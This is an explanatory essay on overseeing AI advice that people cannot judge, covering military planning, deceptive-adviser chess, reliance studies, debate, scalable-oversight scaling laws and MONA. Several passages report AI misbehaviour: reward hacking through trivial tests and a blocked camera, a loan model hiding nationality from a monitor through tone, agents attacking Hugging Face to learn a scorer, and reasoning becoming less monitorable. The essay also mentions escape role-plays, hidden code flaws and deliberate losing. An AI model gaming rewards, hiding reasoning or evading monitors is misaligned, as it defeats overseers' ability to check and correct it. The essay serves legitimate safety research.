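A system that only gives advice cannot break into another company's computers by itself, because a person has to act on what it recommends. Armed forces are exploring the use of AI for advice. Staff officers at a military headquarters prepare possible courses of action, which the commander adopts, changes or rejects, and software could do some of the officers' work. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the US Army has spent several years trying out generative AI in planning and command exercises, and calls the technology's true effect on human decision-making unexplored.

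### The commander's problem

Thomas Simpson of the University of Oxford argues that a commander in this position has less control than she seems to have. The system adds little if it recommends what she would have done anyway. It is most valuable when it suggests plans that neither she nor the enemy would have thought of. He calls this property unpredictable brilliance, meaning that the decision is good but experts would neither have foreseen it nor have accepted it as good. The commander is therefore least able to assess the system's most valuable advice.

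In Simpson's example, the system recommends sending a tank into a town, where commanders would normally send infantry because soldiers at close range can easily destroy tanks. The system may have calculated that the nearby streets are almost certainly empty, and that a tank can quickly drive the enemy from positions near a bridge on the far side of the town. But the commander may not see these calculations, only a plan that breaks a well-founded rule. Simpson blames commanders who broke this rule for a significant share of Russia's casualties in the first year of its invasion of Ukraine.

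The plan could lose the battle or kill the crew. Even a plan that reduces the total danger usually increases it for someone. Suppose the normal plan gives each of 40 infantry soldiers a 5% chance of dying, and the tank plan gives each of four crew members a 25% chance. The expected number of deaths falls from two to one, but each crew member faces five times the risk an infantry soldier would have faced. The commander has to impose that risk without being able to check the numbers.

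Simpson argues that a person who cannot judge the advice has only the system's general record to guide her. The people who developed, tested and approved the system established that record, and she did not.

Advice that a person cannot judge changes what it means to have a human in the loop. A person is in the loop if a weapon needs their approval before it attacks, and on the loop if they only monitor it and can step in. Simpson imagines a future naval gun that must hit 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve the strikes. The operator is in the loop but has only five milliseconds per target, so holding her liable for a mistaken strike would be exploitative. He thinks a commander who receives advice she cannot assess is in much the same position, even if she has plenty of time.

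Responsibility then moves to the people and institutions that authorise the system and regulate its use. The commander must still confirm that the situation suits the system and follow the guidance on using it. Simpson holds that if she does both, she deserves neither blame for a bad result nor praise for a good one. There may be nobody to blame, because an institution can be responsible for a risk that it was right to accept.

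He concludes that commanders have a duty to follow a system's advice if their military knows that the advice helps them achieve their objectives at less risk to their own personnel and civilians.

### Which record matters

Simpson's term applies only to advice that turns out well, but a commander has to decide whether to follow advice before she knows how it will turn out. He accepts this, but his main example shows that it can be hard to know even afterwards. He calls move 37 brilliant because it proved decisive, but later analysis with stronger programs casts doubt on that. A military would have much more trouble working out which of its system's plans had won a battle.

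The general record can also mislead her. Suppose a system recommends plans in 1,000 exercises. In 900 of them, it recommends roughly what the staff would have done, and 828 of those plans succeed. In the other 100, it recommends something the staff consider a mistake, and 72 succeed. Its general record is 90%, but its record is only 72% when the commander has to choose between the system and her staff. If the staff's plans would have succeeded in 80 of those 100 exercises, she should overrule the system when they disagree. If they would have succeeded in only 60, she should follow it, even though she cannot see why it is right.

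Simpson says a person can assess a surprising plan only by the system's general record. But testers can keep a separate record of the cases where the person and the system disagree. Simpson notes that in war nobody learns how the rejected plan would have turned out, but testers can run both plans in a simulated exercise. They would need many disagreements to estimate the system's success rate precisely. With only 100, an observed rate of 72% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 63% to 81%.

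According to a US Army War College publication, a reliability record works well for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can in principle check an identification and retrain the software if it is wrong. The publication describes planning software as a different challenge.

Even a system that has done well in past disagreements with commanders may not continue to do so. Simpson acknowledges that exercises differ from operations because "the enemy has a vote", and that each side keeps adapting to the other. KataGo likewise lost games to an opponent trained to exploit it, though its record against ordinary opponents gave no reason to expect this. Simpson takes adaptation in war to mean that commanders will repeatedly have to decide whether to trust the system. It also limits the duty to comply, which applies only while the military knows that the advice is better. The military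 may not know this for long if the enemy adapts quickly.

### Patients and soldiers

Simpson considers an objection from medicine, where several bioethicists argue that a diagnostic system may weaken patients' trust in their doctor and their part in the decision, even if it gets better results than doctors. A patient who wants reasons for a treatment may refuse it if she doesn't get them, and accept a worse outcome. Simpson replies that soldiers have no such choice. They accepted orders and danger when they joined, and their commander must not give up better results to have a plan she can explain.

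Explanations help people find mistakes, but this reply treats them mainly as something people value for their own sake. If the system states that its plan depends on empty streets, the commander can send a drone to check. Soldiers may have no right to hear the reasons, but they cannot refuse the order, so they have even more need for someone to check those reasons first. Civilians in the town have not consented to the danger at all.

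### The case for "alien" advice

In *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, the analyst Paul Scharre (2023) expects the forces that understand and use AI's "often alien forms of cognition" to gain the greatest military advantage. He argues that game programs have beaten people by playing differently as well as faster. For example, OpenAI Five moved its characters around the map more flexibly than human teams do, and it calculated very precisely when a badly wounded character should risk an attack.

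Scharre also describes how brittle such programs can be. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games. But in one match, an audience chose a poor set of characters for it, and it kept using its familiar tactics and played badly. OpenAI's researchers also had to modify it whenever the developer changed the game. Someone who knew only its win rate would have trusted it too much in these cases.

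He therefore recommends more prototypes, experiments and wargames, so that soldiers learn a system's strengths and weaknesses. He expects them to accept quicker reflexes more easily than a plan whose purpose they cannot see. In an October 2025 interview summarised by Luisa Rodriguez, he argued that the pressure for speed will push people out of the loop, though he thinks this will take decades.

### Advisers who want the player to lose

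*Deception Chess* describes an informal experiment from November 2023 in which a chess player had three stronger advisers. One wanted the player to win, and the other two secretly wanted the player to lose. The organiser meant this to resemble people taking advice from AI systems that may be working against them.

The first player, Alex, had a rating of very roughly 800–900, and the advisers had ratings of 1,500–1,600. The opponent was a computer program, which the organiser estimated at 1,200–1,300. By those estimates, Alex would score about one point in 11 games when playing alone. The four discussed the moves online for about two and a half hours, and Alex won.

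But Alex was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had mostly given good advice to build trust for a later betrayal, but the computer played too badly for the plan to work. At move 21, the liar invented a worry that Alex's queen might get trapped. Alex believed it and played a quieter move. Analysis by a chess program later showed that the danger was real, and that the honest adviser had been recommending a serious mistake. Near the end, everyone distrusted a sacrifice that the honest adviser thought would win easily, and Alex didn't play it.

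Alex focused on judging the moves rather than the advisers, and avoided risky positions even when the advisers strongly recommended them. Judging the suggestions felt much easier to Alex than finding good moves, but Alex doubted that this approach would still work if the advisers were much stronger.

The second player, Max, was new to chess and lost. His advisers had ratings of about 1,900 on Chess.com, and the computer's official rating there was 1,400. At the decisive moment, one of the liars suggested capturing a rook, and the honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder. Max, who was short of time, took the rook and lost his queen. He said afterwards that he was sure the adviser who suggested the capture had been lying. He had also misunderstood the chess notation and thought there was only one liar.

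The organiser ran only two games, with different players and opponents, so they cannot show how often people would succeed, and none of the advisers was superhuman. But Alex won while trusting a dishonest adviser, and Max lost despite correctly suspecting one, so identifying a liar is evidently not the same as choosing a good move.

### What controlled studies have found

According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), people rely on AI appropriately if they can tell correct advice from wrong advice and act on the difference. They over-rely if they accept wrong advice and under-rely if they reject correct advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures this by taking the cases where a person first disagreed with the system and counting how often they accepted its advice when it was right and when it was wrong. Someone who accepts it 80% of the time in both cases is not judging the advice,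 although they will still do well if the system is nearly always right.

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) tested advice from CICERO, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, on 41 players over 12 games. CICERO was better at choosing moves than the players it advised. Each turn, the researchers randomly assigned each player to get advice on moves, advice on messages to other players, both or neither. Novices accepted 32.6% of the move advice, and experienced players accepted 6.4%. Novices who received both kinds of advice performed at about the level of experienced players.

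The low acceptance rates may exaggerate how much good advice people rejected, because the program produced new advice each time a player sent a message. At the start of a turn, about 80% of the novices' moves matched the program's advice. Gu and colleagues also think that players benefited from reading advice they did not follow.

A stronger adviser's best move can be bad advice. Suppose move A wins 90% of the time if the adviser plays the rest of the game but 40% if the person does, while move B wins 70% and 60% of the time. The person should play B. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 20 chess players. The researchers trained a network on human games to predict how well players of a given rating would do after each move. The 20 players then continued from positions where the researchers had already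 made the move that Stockfish rated best, the move that the network rated best or a typical human move.

Across 600 games, players rated below 2,000 did significantly better after the network's move than after Stockfish's. The difference exceeded 35 percentage points for the weakest group and disappeared for the strongest. These figures overstate the usual effect because the researchers chose positions where they expected a large effect. In simulated games from random positions, the advantage was just over two points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for those rated 2,400. Simpson's commander could face the same problem if she adopts a brilliant plan without knowing why it should work and has to improvise when something goes wrong.

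*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on what people do when AI advice is wrong. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, they did so 36% of the time without access to AI advice and 6% with it.

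In a later experiment that also measured confidence, access to advice cut accuracy from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76. Some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. They asked for advice less often and were more accurate than the others, but they declined to answer only 2% of the time when advice was available and 21% when it was not. In the next experiment, the researchers reminded participants of these stakes before every question, and participants declined to answer 8% of the time with advice available and 41% without it.

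Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately picked questions that the model could not answer, so their study does not show how well people rely on AI in general. The participants had no record of the model's performance on such questions, and deferring to it might have been sensible in other cases. But people who do not know an answer most need to notice that an adviser may not know it either, and these participants became more confident instead.

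Expertise seems to help only a little. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares professional tutors with online participants on decisions about teaching. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and online participants did so 75.5% of the time. Both groups did worse than people who saw no suggestion.

People do not follow AI advice about everything. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with an AI model or another person, but neither kind of conversation changed how much people gave. However, the decision depended on the participants' own values, so they had less reason to think that an adviser knew better.

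### When deference is reasonable

These experiments do not settle how an experienced commander would behave, but they make it risky to assume that she will catch bad advice just because she has to approve it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that systems that reduce mental workload can also encourage people to hand over too much of their judgement.

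It can be reasonable to follow advice that one cannot judge, but only if testers have shown that the system does better than people when the two disagree. The new case must also resemble the ones they tested, and whoever carries out the plan must be about as skilled as the people who did so in the tests.

Finally, nobody who gains from the system's errors should be able to influence its advice or the situation it is assessing. A good record is much weaker evidence if the adviser may have built it to gain trust, as the liar did with Alex. This condition is usually harder for a commander to meet than for a doctor, because a commander has an enemy who may study the system to find out what it misses. The enemy might then leave the streets looking empty so that the system recommends sending a tank.

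## Can overseers be helped to judge such strategies, or systems trained to avoid them?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper from April 2025, introduces amplified oversight with the example of a person trying to work out how good one of AlphaGo's moves is. Amplified oversight means methods that help people judge outputs too hard to judge unaided. Its aim is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit.

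Most of these methods use AI systems to point out the reasons to overseers. For example, lawyers would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but if a second AI system points to a few lines that defeat the client's purpose, a lawyer can check those lines quickly.

Other researchers would rather keep systems from learning strategies that overseers would need help to judge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take AlphaGo as evidence that trained systems will go beyond the strategies human experts can understand. While amplified oversight tries to help people understand more strategies, their method tries to keep the system to those that experts can already understand, and they accept that this may make it perform worse.

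### Debating a Go move

A lawyer who sees only the second system's complaint may not be able to tell whether the complaint is sound. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) therefore proposed letting two copies of a system argue before a human judge. In training, each copy gets a reward for winning. After training, the system can give answers without holding a debate each time.

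"AI Safety via Debate" explains the idea of debate with Go. If AlphaZero shows someone a move, that person cannot judge it unless they are about as strong as AlphaZero. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show a countermove, the first copy can answer it, and the two can continue to the end of the game. Even a novice can then count the score.

Suppose the dispute is about AlphaGo's move 37, and call the copies Alice and Bob. Alice says Black should play at P10. Bob replies that White can answer at Q10 and firm up the right side, as some people thought at the time. Alice must then show how Black profits after Q10, and Bob must find White's best reply to that. They stop when one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind. A strong amateur might be able to judge the position once the right side is settled, while a novice might have to see the whole game.

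The debate stays short because it follows a single line of play. A full proof of a forced mate in 20 moves can contain more than a billion lines. In a debate, Bob picks one reply at each turn, so the judge sees only 20 moves by White and 19 by Black. If any line avoids the mate, Bob should choose it. The judge relies on Bob's skill and wish to win instead of searching every line.

The same method works for some questions outside games. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 prime numbers up to 1,024, when there are 172. Bob asks her to split the count, and she says 97 up to 512 and 76 above it. The second figure should be 75, so Bob challenges that half, and Alice has to split it again. After ten splits only one number is left, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the count Alice split, and then whether the last number is prime.

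Irving and colleagues describe this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a judge who can only make quick checks. If Alice gives an answer x and nobody challenges it, H can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H accepts x". If Bob may reply with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts x and y". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough turns, perfect debaters could settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since no real system debates perfectly.

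### Where debate can fail

Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This claim can fail even without any intent to deceive. If two copies of the original KataGo debated a position with a large ring of stones, both would rate the ring as safe. Neither would search for the capture, so the line of play would probably end with the ring still on the board, and the judge would count it as alive. A program trained to attack KataGo would be a much better opponent.

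One line of play is also weak evidence when the debaters play imperfectly. Suppose Black wins 55% of games after move 37, at P10, and 50% after the best alternative. The debaters would have to play about 800 games from each position to distinguish that difference clearly from chance. A debate would therefore be much better at exposing a blunder that loses a group than at settling whether move 37 was slightly better than an ordinary move.

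A dishonest debater can also use an argument that is too long for anyone to search for the error. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can be confident that the conclusion is wrong but have only a 1% chance of challenging the false step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, as unsolved.

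Another trick is to give different answers in different branches of the argument. Alice might call a group of stones safe when Bob attacks it and doomed when its safety would help him. A proposed remedy, cross-examination, lets Bob erase Alice's memory of the debate and ask her whether the group is safe. Her answer then binds her in the main debate.

Debate also needs some fact that the judge can check directly. Without one, two debaters could argue forever about whether a coin landed heads, or whether the streets in Simpson's tank example are empty. In Go the judge can see the whole board, but the reasons for a move may be hard to explain. KataGo's developer doubts that anyone can put the reasons for move 37 into words, and Google DeepMind's paper acknowledges that some good decisions may have no short justification. Playing out the moves avoids this problem in Go because the final score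 can be counted, but most decisions have no such score.

Finally, the judge may be too weak. Irving and colleagues worry that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, which can lead a judge to believe a false claim. The judge may also be unable to follow a true one. They imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which the debaters narrow their dispute to one small inference that uses concepts the judge has never met. Irving and colleagues would therefore instruct judges to reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard and successfully defends that admission.

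### What experiments on debate have found

In the first experiment, the judge was a neural network that had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It got 59.4% right when the pixels were random. Irving and colleagues then had two programs that could see the whole image take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The program arguing for the true digit won on 88.9% of the images, even though its opponent could pick the most promising of the nine false digits. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

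Part of this success came from requiring the liar to name its digit in advance. Without this requirement, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest side's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%. The programs also could not lie about a pixel, whereas a debater using words can make false claims.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested debates with human judges who had only limited access to the texts being debated. The debaters could quote passages as evidence. The judges gave probabilities, so they could report low confidence when they learned little from a debate. These reports matter because an overseer can still use a method that often fails to settle the question if they know which answers to distrust.

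Google DeepMind's paper reviews this study and related work up to 2024, whose results are mixed. Debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 replaced them. In two earlier studies, human debates of only one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In another study, people with no coding experience judged debates about code, with mostly negative results. Training language models to debate by self-play raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

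Many of these experiments showed the debaters a text that was hidden from the judge. When Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the judge and the debaters the same information in 2024, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weaker model that served as judge. The Go commentators of 2016 could likewise see every stone that AlphaGo could, but they lacked its judgement. Success with hidden texts is therefore limited evidence that debate would have helped them.

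### Weaker judges of stronger models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how quickly oversight gets worse as the overseen system becomes more capable relative to its overseer. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to evade oversight and the other tries to prevent this. In one, a model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects the code. The others were a debate, the party game Mafia (in which players try to identify a secret killer) and a role-play about an AI system trying to escape from a company.

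From the results they fitted a line for how each side's rating in a game rises with general capability. As their measure of capability they took ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. The lines give these estimates of how often oversight succeeds when the overseen system is 400 points more capable than the overseer:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
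|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Escape role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, more capable debaters were no better at winning over the judge, while more capable judges did better on most question sets. In the code game, more capable attackers won more often, but only because more of their hidden flaws worked. The working flaws were no harder for the inspecting model to spot.

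These estimates already allow for the best number of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose, for example, that overseers have a 400-point advantage over equally capable opponents, and each point of capability adds one point to either side's rating in the game. Against a system 400 points more capable, the overseer has no advantage left and wins 50% of the time. With one intermediate model, the overseer in each of the two rounds has a 200-point lead and wins 76% of the time, so the chance of winning both rounds is 58%. Adding a second intermediate model lowers the overall chance to about 56%, because the overseers must win a third round.

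If the task gives overseers no such advantage, a chain of overseers does worse than direct oversight. Direct oversight across a 400-point gap then succeeds 9% of the time, while two rounds across 200 points each both succeed only 6% of the time.

Engels and colleagues told the models to be deceptive, and they note that a model trained to deceive might behave differently. Their games are also simple, and role-playing an escape is much easier than escaping. The percentages are best used to compare kinds of oversight, not as forecasts.

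Weak-to-strong training trains a strong model on a weaker overseer's labels, mistakes included, without trying to improve the overseer's judgements. The hope is that the strong model will learn what the overseer meant and not copy the mistakes. In 2023, OpenAI tested this by using small language models to oversee larger ones on tasks that included chess puzzles. Its researchers measured how much of the performance gap between the two models the training closed. For example, if the weak model solves 30% of puzzles, and the strong model solves 70% when trained on correct labels but 40% when trained on the weak model's labels, the training has closed a quarter of the gap.

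On the chess puzzles, the smallest overseers closed almost none of the gap. Overseers closer in size to the model they trained sometimes closed more than 40%, but a given overseer closed less of it as the trained model grew. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to train a superhuman player on human experts' judgments. In its paper, Google DeepMind adds that researchers lack a good theory of when a model will generalise from flawed labels in the intended way, and it puts more hope in debate.

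### Rewarding only plans the overseer can foresee

When a program learns to play Go, ordinary training rewards each move for whatever follows from it. Move 37 gets credit for a win 174 moves later, whether or not anyone can see the connection. This is how programs discover both moves that experts don't expect and tricks that take several steps to work.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It rewards a step only for its immediate result plus an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later. With r for the reward at each step, the two methods give the first step of a task these scores:

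ordinary training: r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … + the last reward

MONA: r₁ + the overseer's approval of step 1

The overseer must give the approval before seeing the outcome. The system can still learn long plans, but from the overseer's foresight rather than its own experience of what worked.

A two-step task illustrates the difference. A language model writes tests for a piece of code, then writes the code, and its reward for the code is the share of those tests that the code passes. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the overseer can check that the tests are correct but only partly recognizes the value of varied tests.

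| Tests in step 1 | Overseer's score for the tests | Reward for the code in step 2 | Ordinary score for step 1 | MONA's score for step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 0.90 |
| Varied | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.65 | 0.95 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the second step easy, while MONA favours varied tests even though the overseer never noticed the trick. But if the overseer had scored the trivial tests at 1.00, perhaps because simple tests are easier to get right, MONA would have favoured them too.

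Farquhar and colleagues ran this task with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 649 training problems. They trained the model ten times with each method, using the same rewards for both. With ordinary training, the model scored better on its own tests and worse on a separate set of good tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but better on the good ones, and its code sorted the list.

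In their second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while income and expenses did so only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3).

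The model scored above 0.4 with ordinary training and about 0.4 with MONA, and the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 out of 1 in both cases. The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For two applicants with identical finances, its summaries described the Welsh applicant's debt-to-income ratio as "very low" but the English applicant's margin as needing "careful consideration". When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not change.

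The third experiment used a small grid on which a program pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns one point, and each move subtracts 0.01. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. If the program pushes one box in after five moves, it scores 0.95. If it uses 15 moves to block the camera with one box and then push both in, it scores 1.85.

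*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for this experiment from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary program blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of games, and did what the designers wanted in 7.7%. The MONA program did what the designers wanted in 99.9% of games and never blocked the camera to score twice.

The MONA program in that comparison had an ideal overseer, because the researchers calculated its approval using a program that already solved the task properly. Heath instead used approval from a model that had learned from examples. The best version still never cheated, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of games. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might close much of the gap with the original program's results.

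In another test with the loans, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the summary. The cheating came back, because the model could now earn approval by writing summaries that swayed that copy. An overseer who checks how each plan turned out before approving it gradually turns MONA back into ordinary training.

### The price of foresight

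A system rewarded only for what its overseer can foresee also misses good plans that the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues say that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA. In Go, every reward before the end of the game is zero, so the overseer's approval would be the only training signal for move 37. If the commentators in Seoul had been the overseers, they would have judged the move a mistake, and the program would have learned to play elsewhere.

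People can often recognise a good move that they would not have found, and MONA lets a program learn such moves, so the program can play better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each possible move, the resulting program plays at least as well as the expert. It can play better because it compares every move, whereas the expert may overlook some. But it cannot learn to prefer a move because of a continuation that the expert would never play.

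Giving up unexpected plans, as MONA does, helps least in tasks like Go, where the score already matches the aim. In the loan task, the plans that MONA lost were the ones nobody wanted. Someone choosing between the methods has to guess whether useful or unwanted surprises are more common and matter more, and they can't work that out from the score alone.

MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into one step. In the coding task, a model can look at the tests and write code that lists the expected answers. A system can also mislead the overseer who approves the step. The steps therefore have to be small enough for the overseer to evaluate, and debate or another form of amplified oversight could help with that evaluation. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the day, because the harm those systems could do was limited. They advised closer monitoring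 first, 18 months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Programs that play like people

Another way to keep a chess program within human understanding is to train it only on human games. Maia, developed by researchers at Cornell, the University of Toronto and Microsoft, learned to predict the moves of online players at particular rating levels. It uses no tree search. Maia correctly predicts a person's move about half the time, much more often than an engine such as Stockfish does. It plays at a human level and makes mistakes.

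Human-regularised search tries to keep more of the strength. It rewards a program for finding good moves but charges it for departing from a network that imitates people. The program then picks each move with a probability proportional to:

P × e^(Q/λ)

P is the probability that a person would play the move, Q is the value the search finds for that move, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily the program is penalized for departing from human play. A very large λ gives pure imitation, and a λ near zero gives a program that chooses moves without regard to how people play.

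If a natural move has a P of 0.4 and a value of 0.50, a strange one has a P of one in ten thousand and a value of 0.55, and λ is 0.02, the program plays the natural move about 330 times as often as the strange one. The strange move would need a value of about 0.67 to become equally likely, so the program passes over hidden improvements smaller than 17 percentage points. But it almost never plays a popular blunder. If another move also has a P of 0.4 but a value of only 0.30, the program plays it about once for every 22,000 times it plays the natural move.

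This explains why a program can get stronger and still play in a fairly human way. Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues reported in 2022 that, in chess and Go, searching in this way produced players that were stronger than the imitating network and better at predicting people's moves. A program can easily avoid some human mistakes without making strange moves. At the top level, however, staying close to human play limits its strength, because the remaining gains come from moves that people don't consider.

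AlphaGo's search also used a network that imitated human players, but its influence on a move shrank as the search visited that move more often. Human-regularised search applies the same penalty to a strange move however long the search runs.

However, a system that behaves like people can still be unsafe. Farquhar and colleagues point out that how far a system has moved from its starting behaviour has no direct link to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. For example, a program could lose on purpose by playing moves that many amateurs would play.

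### Checking a proof without following the discovery

Mathematics is the clearest case in which people can judge a result without understanding how it was found. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs in complete detail. A small program checks each proof and accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check works the same way even if the idea behind the proof is as unexpected as move 37. Some of the mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with proofs verified in Lean, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote those proofs.

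Human overseers still have to check the definitions and the final statement, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Suppose someone wants a theorem about all even numbers above two but mistypes a condition, so that the theorem covers only numbers that are both above two and below two. No such numbers exist, so any statement about all of them is trivially true. Lean would accept the proof, but the proof would establish nothing about even numbers.

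A formal proof is like the full solution to a chess problem, so it helps less with most of the moves this debate is about. One could prove that Black can capture a particular ring of stones in six moves, but nobody could prove that P10 was Black's best move. For a military plan or a business decision, people would first have to agree on a precise definition of success, and the proof would hold only if its factual assumptions were true.

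### Reading a system's reasoning

AlphaGo gave its overseers a move, an estimate of its chance of winning and some lines of play. Many language models write out their reasoning in words before they act, and this reasoning has already revealed things that the actions alone would not have. For example, investigators learned from it that many of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked.

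An overseer can use a system's written reasoning only if it shows what drives the system. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning that a person or program reading it is less able to detect misbehaviour. Overseers can therefore lose the advantage of written reasoning as models change, even if the models still produce it.

The loan experiment shows one way this can happen. The model's summaries carried information that affected its decisions, and the monitor almost never flagged a problem, although it read every word. Many researchers fear that penalising suspicious reasoning teaches a system to hide it. Google DeepMind's paper therefore suggests that developers may want to monitor a system during training without using the monitor's verdicts to train it.

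But the penalty may not have caused the hiding in this case. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still conveyed nationality through tone instead of mentioning it openly. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject, and that the reward for correct decisions then taught it to use tone. If they are right, a model's reasoning could convey information without stating it even if developers left the monitor out of training.

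AI systems will have to do most of this reading, and a monitor can share a system's blind spots or, in the worst case, cooperate with it. Google DeepMind's paper proposes testing monitors with planted examples of bad behaviour that look as much like real records as possible. Such tests should show what kinds of behaviour a monitor tends to miss, as well as how often it misses something. If a monitor misses half of all harmful steps at random, a plan with ten such steps will escape notice about once in 1,000 attempts. If it misses half because it never recognises one kind of step, a plan using only that kind will escape notice every time.
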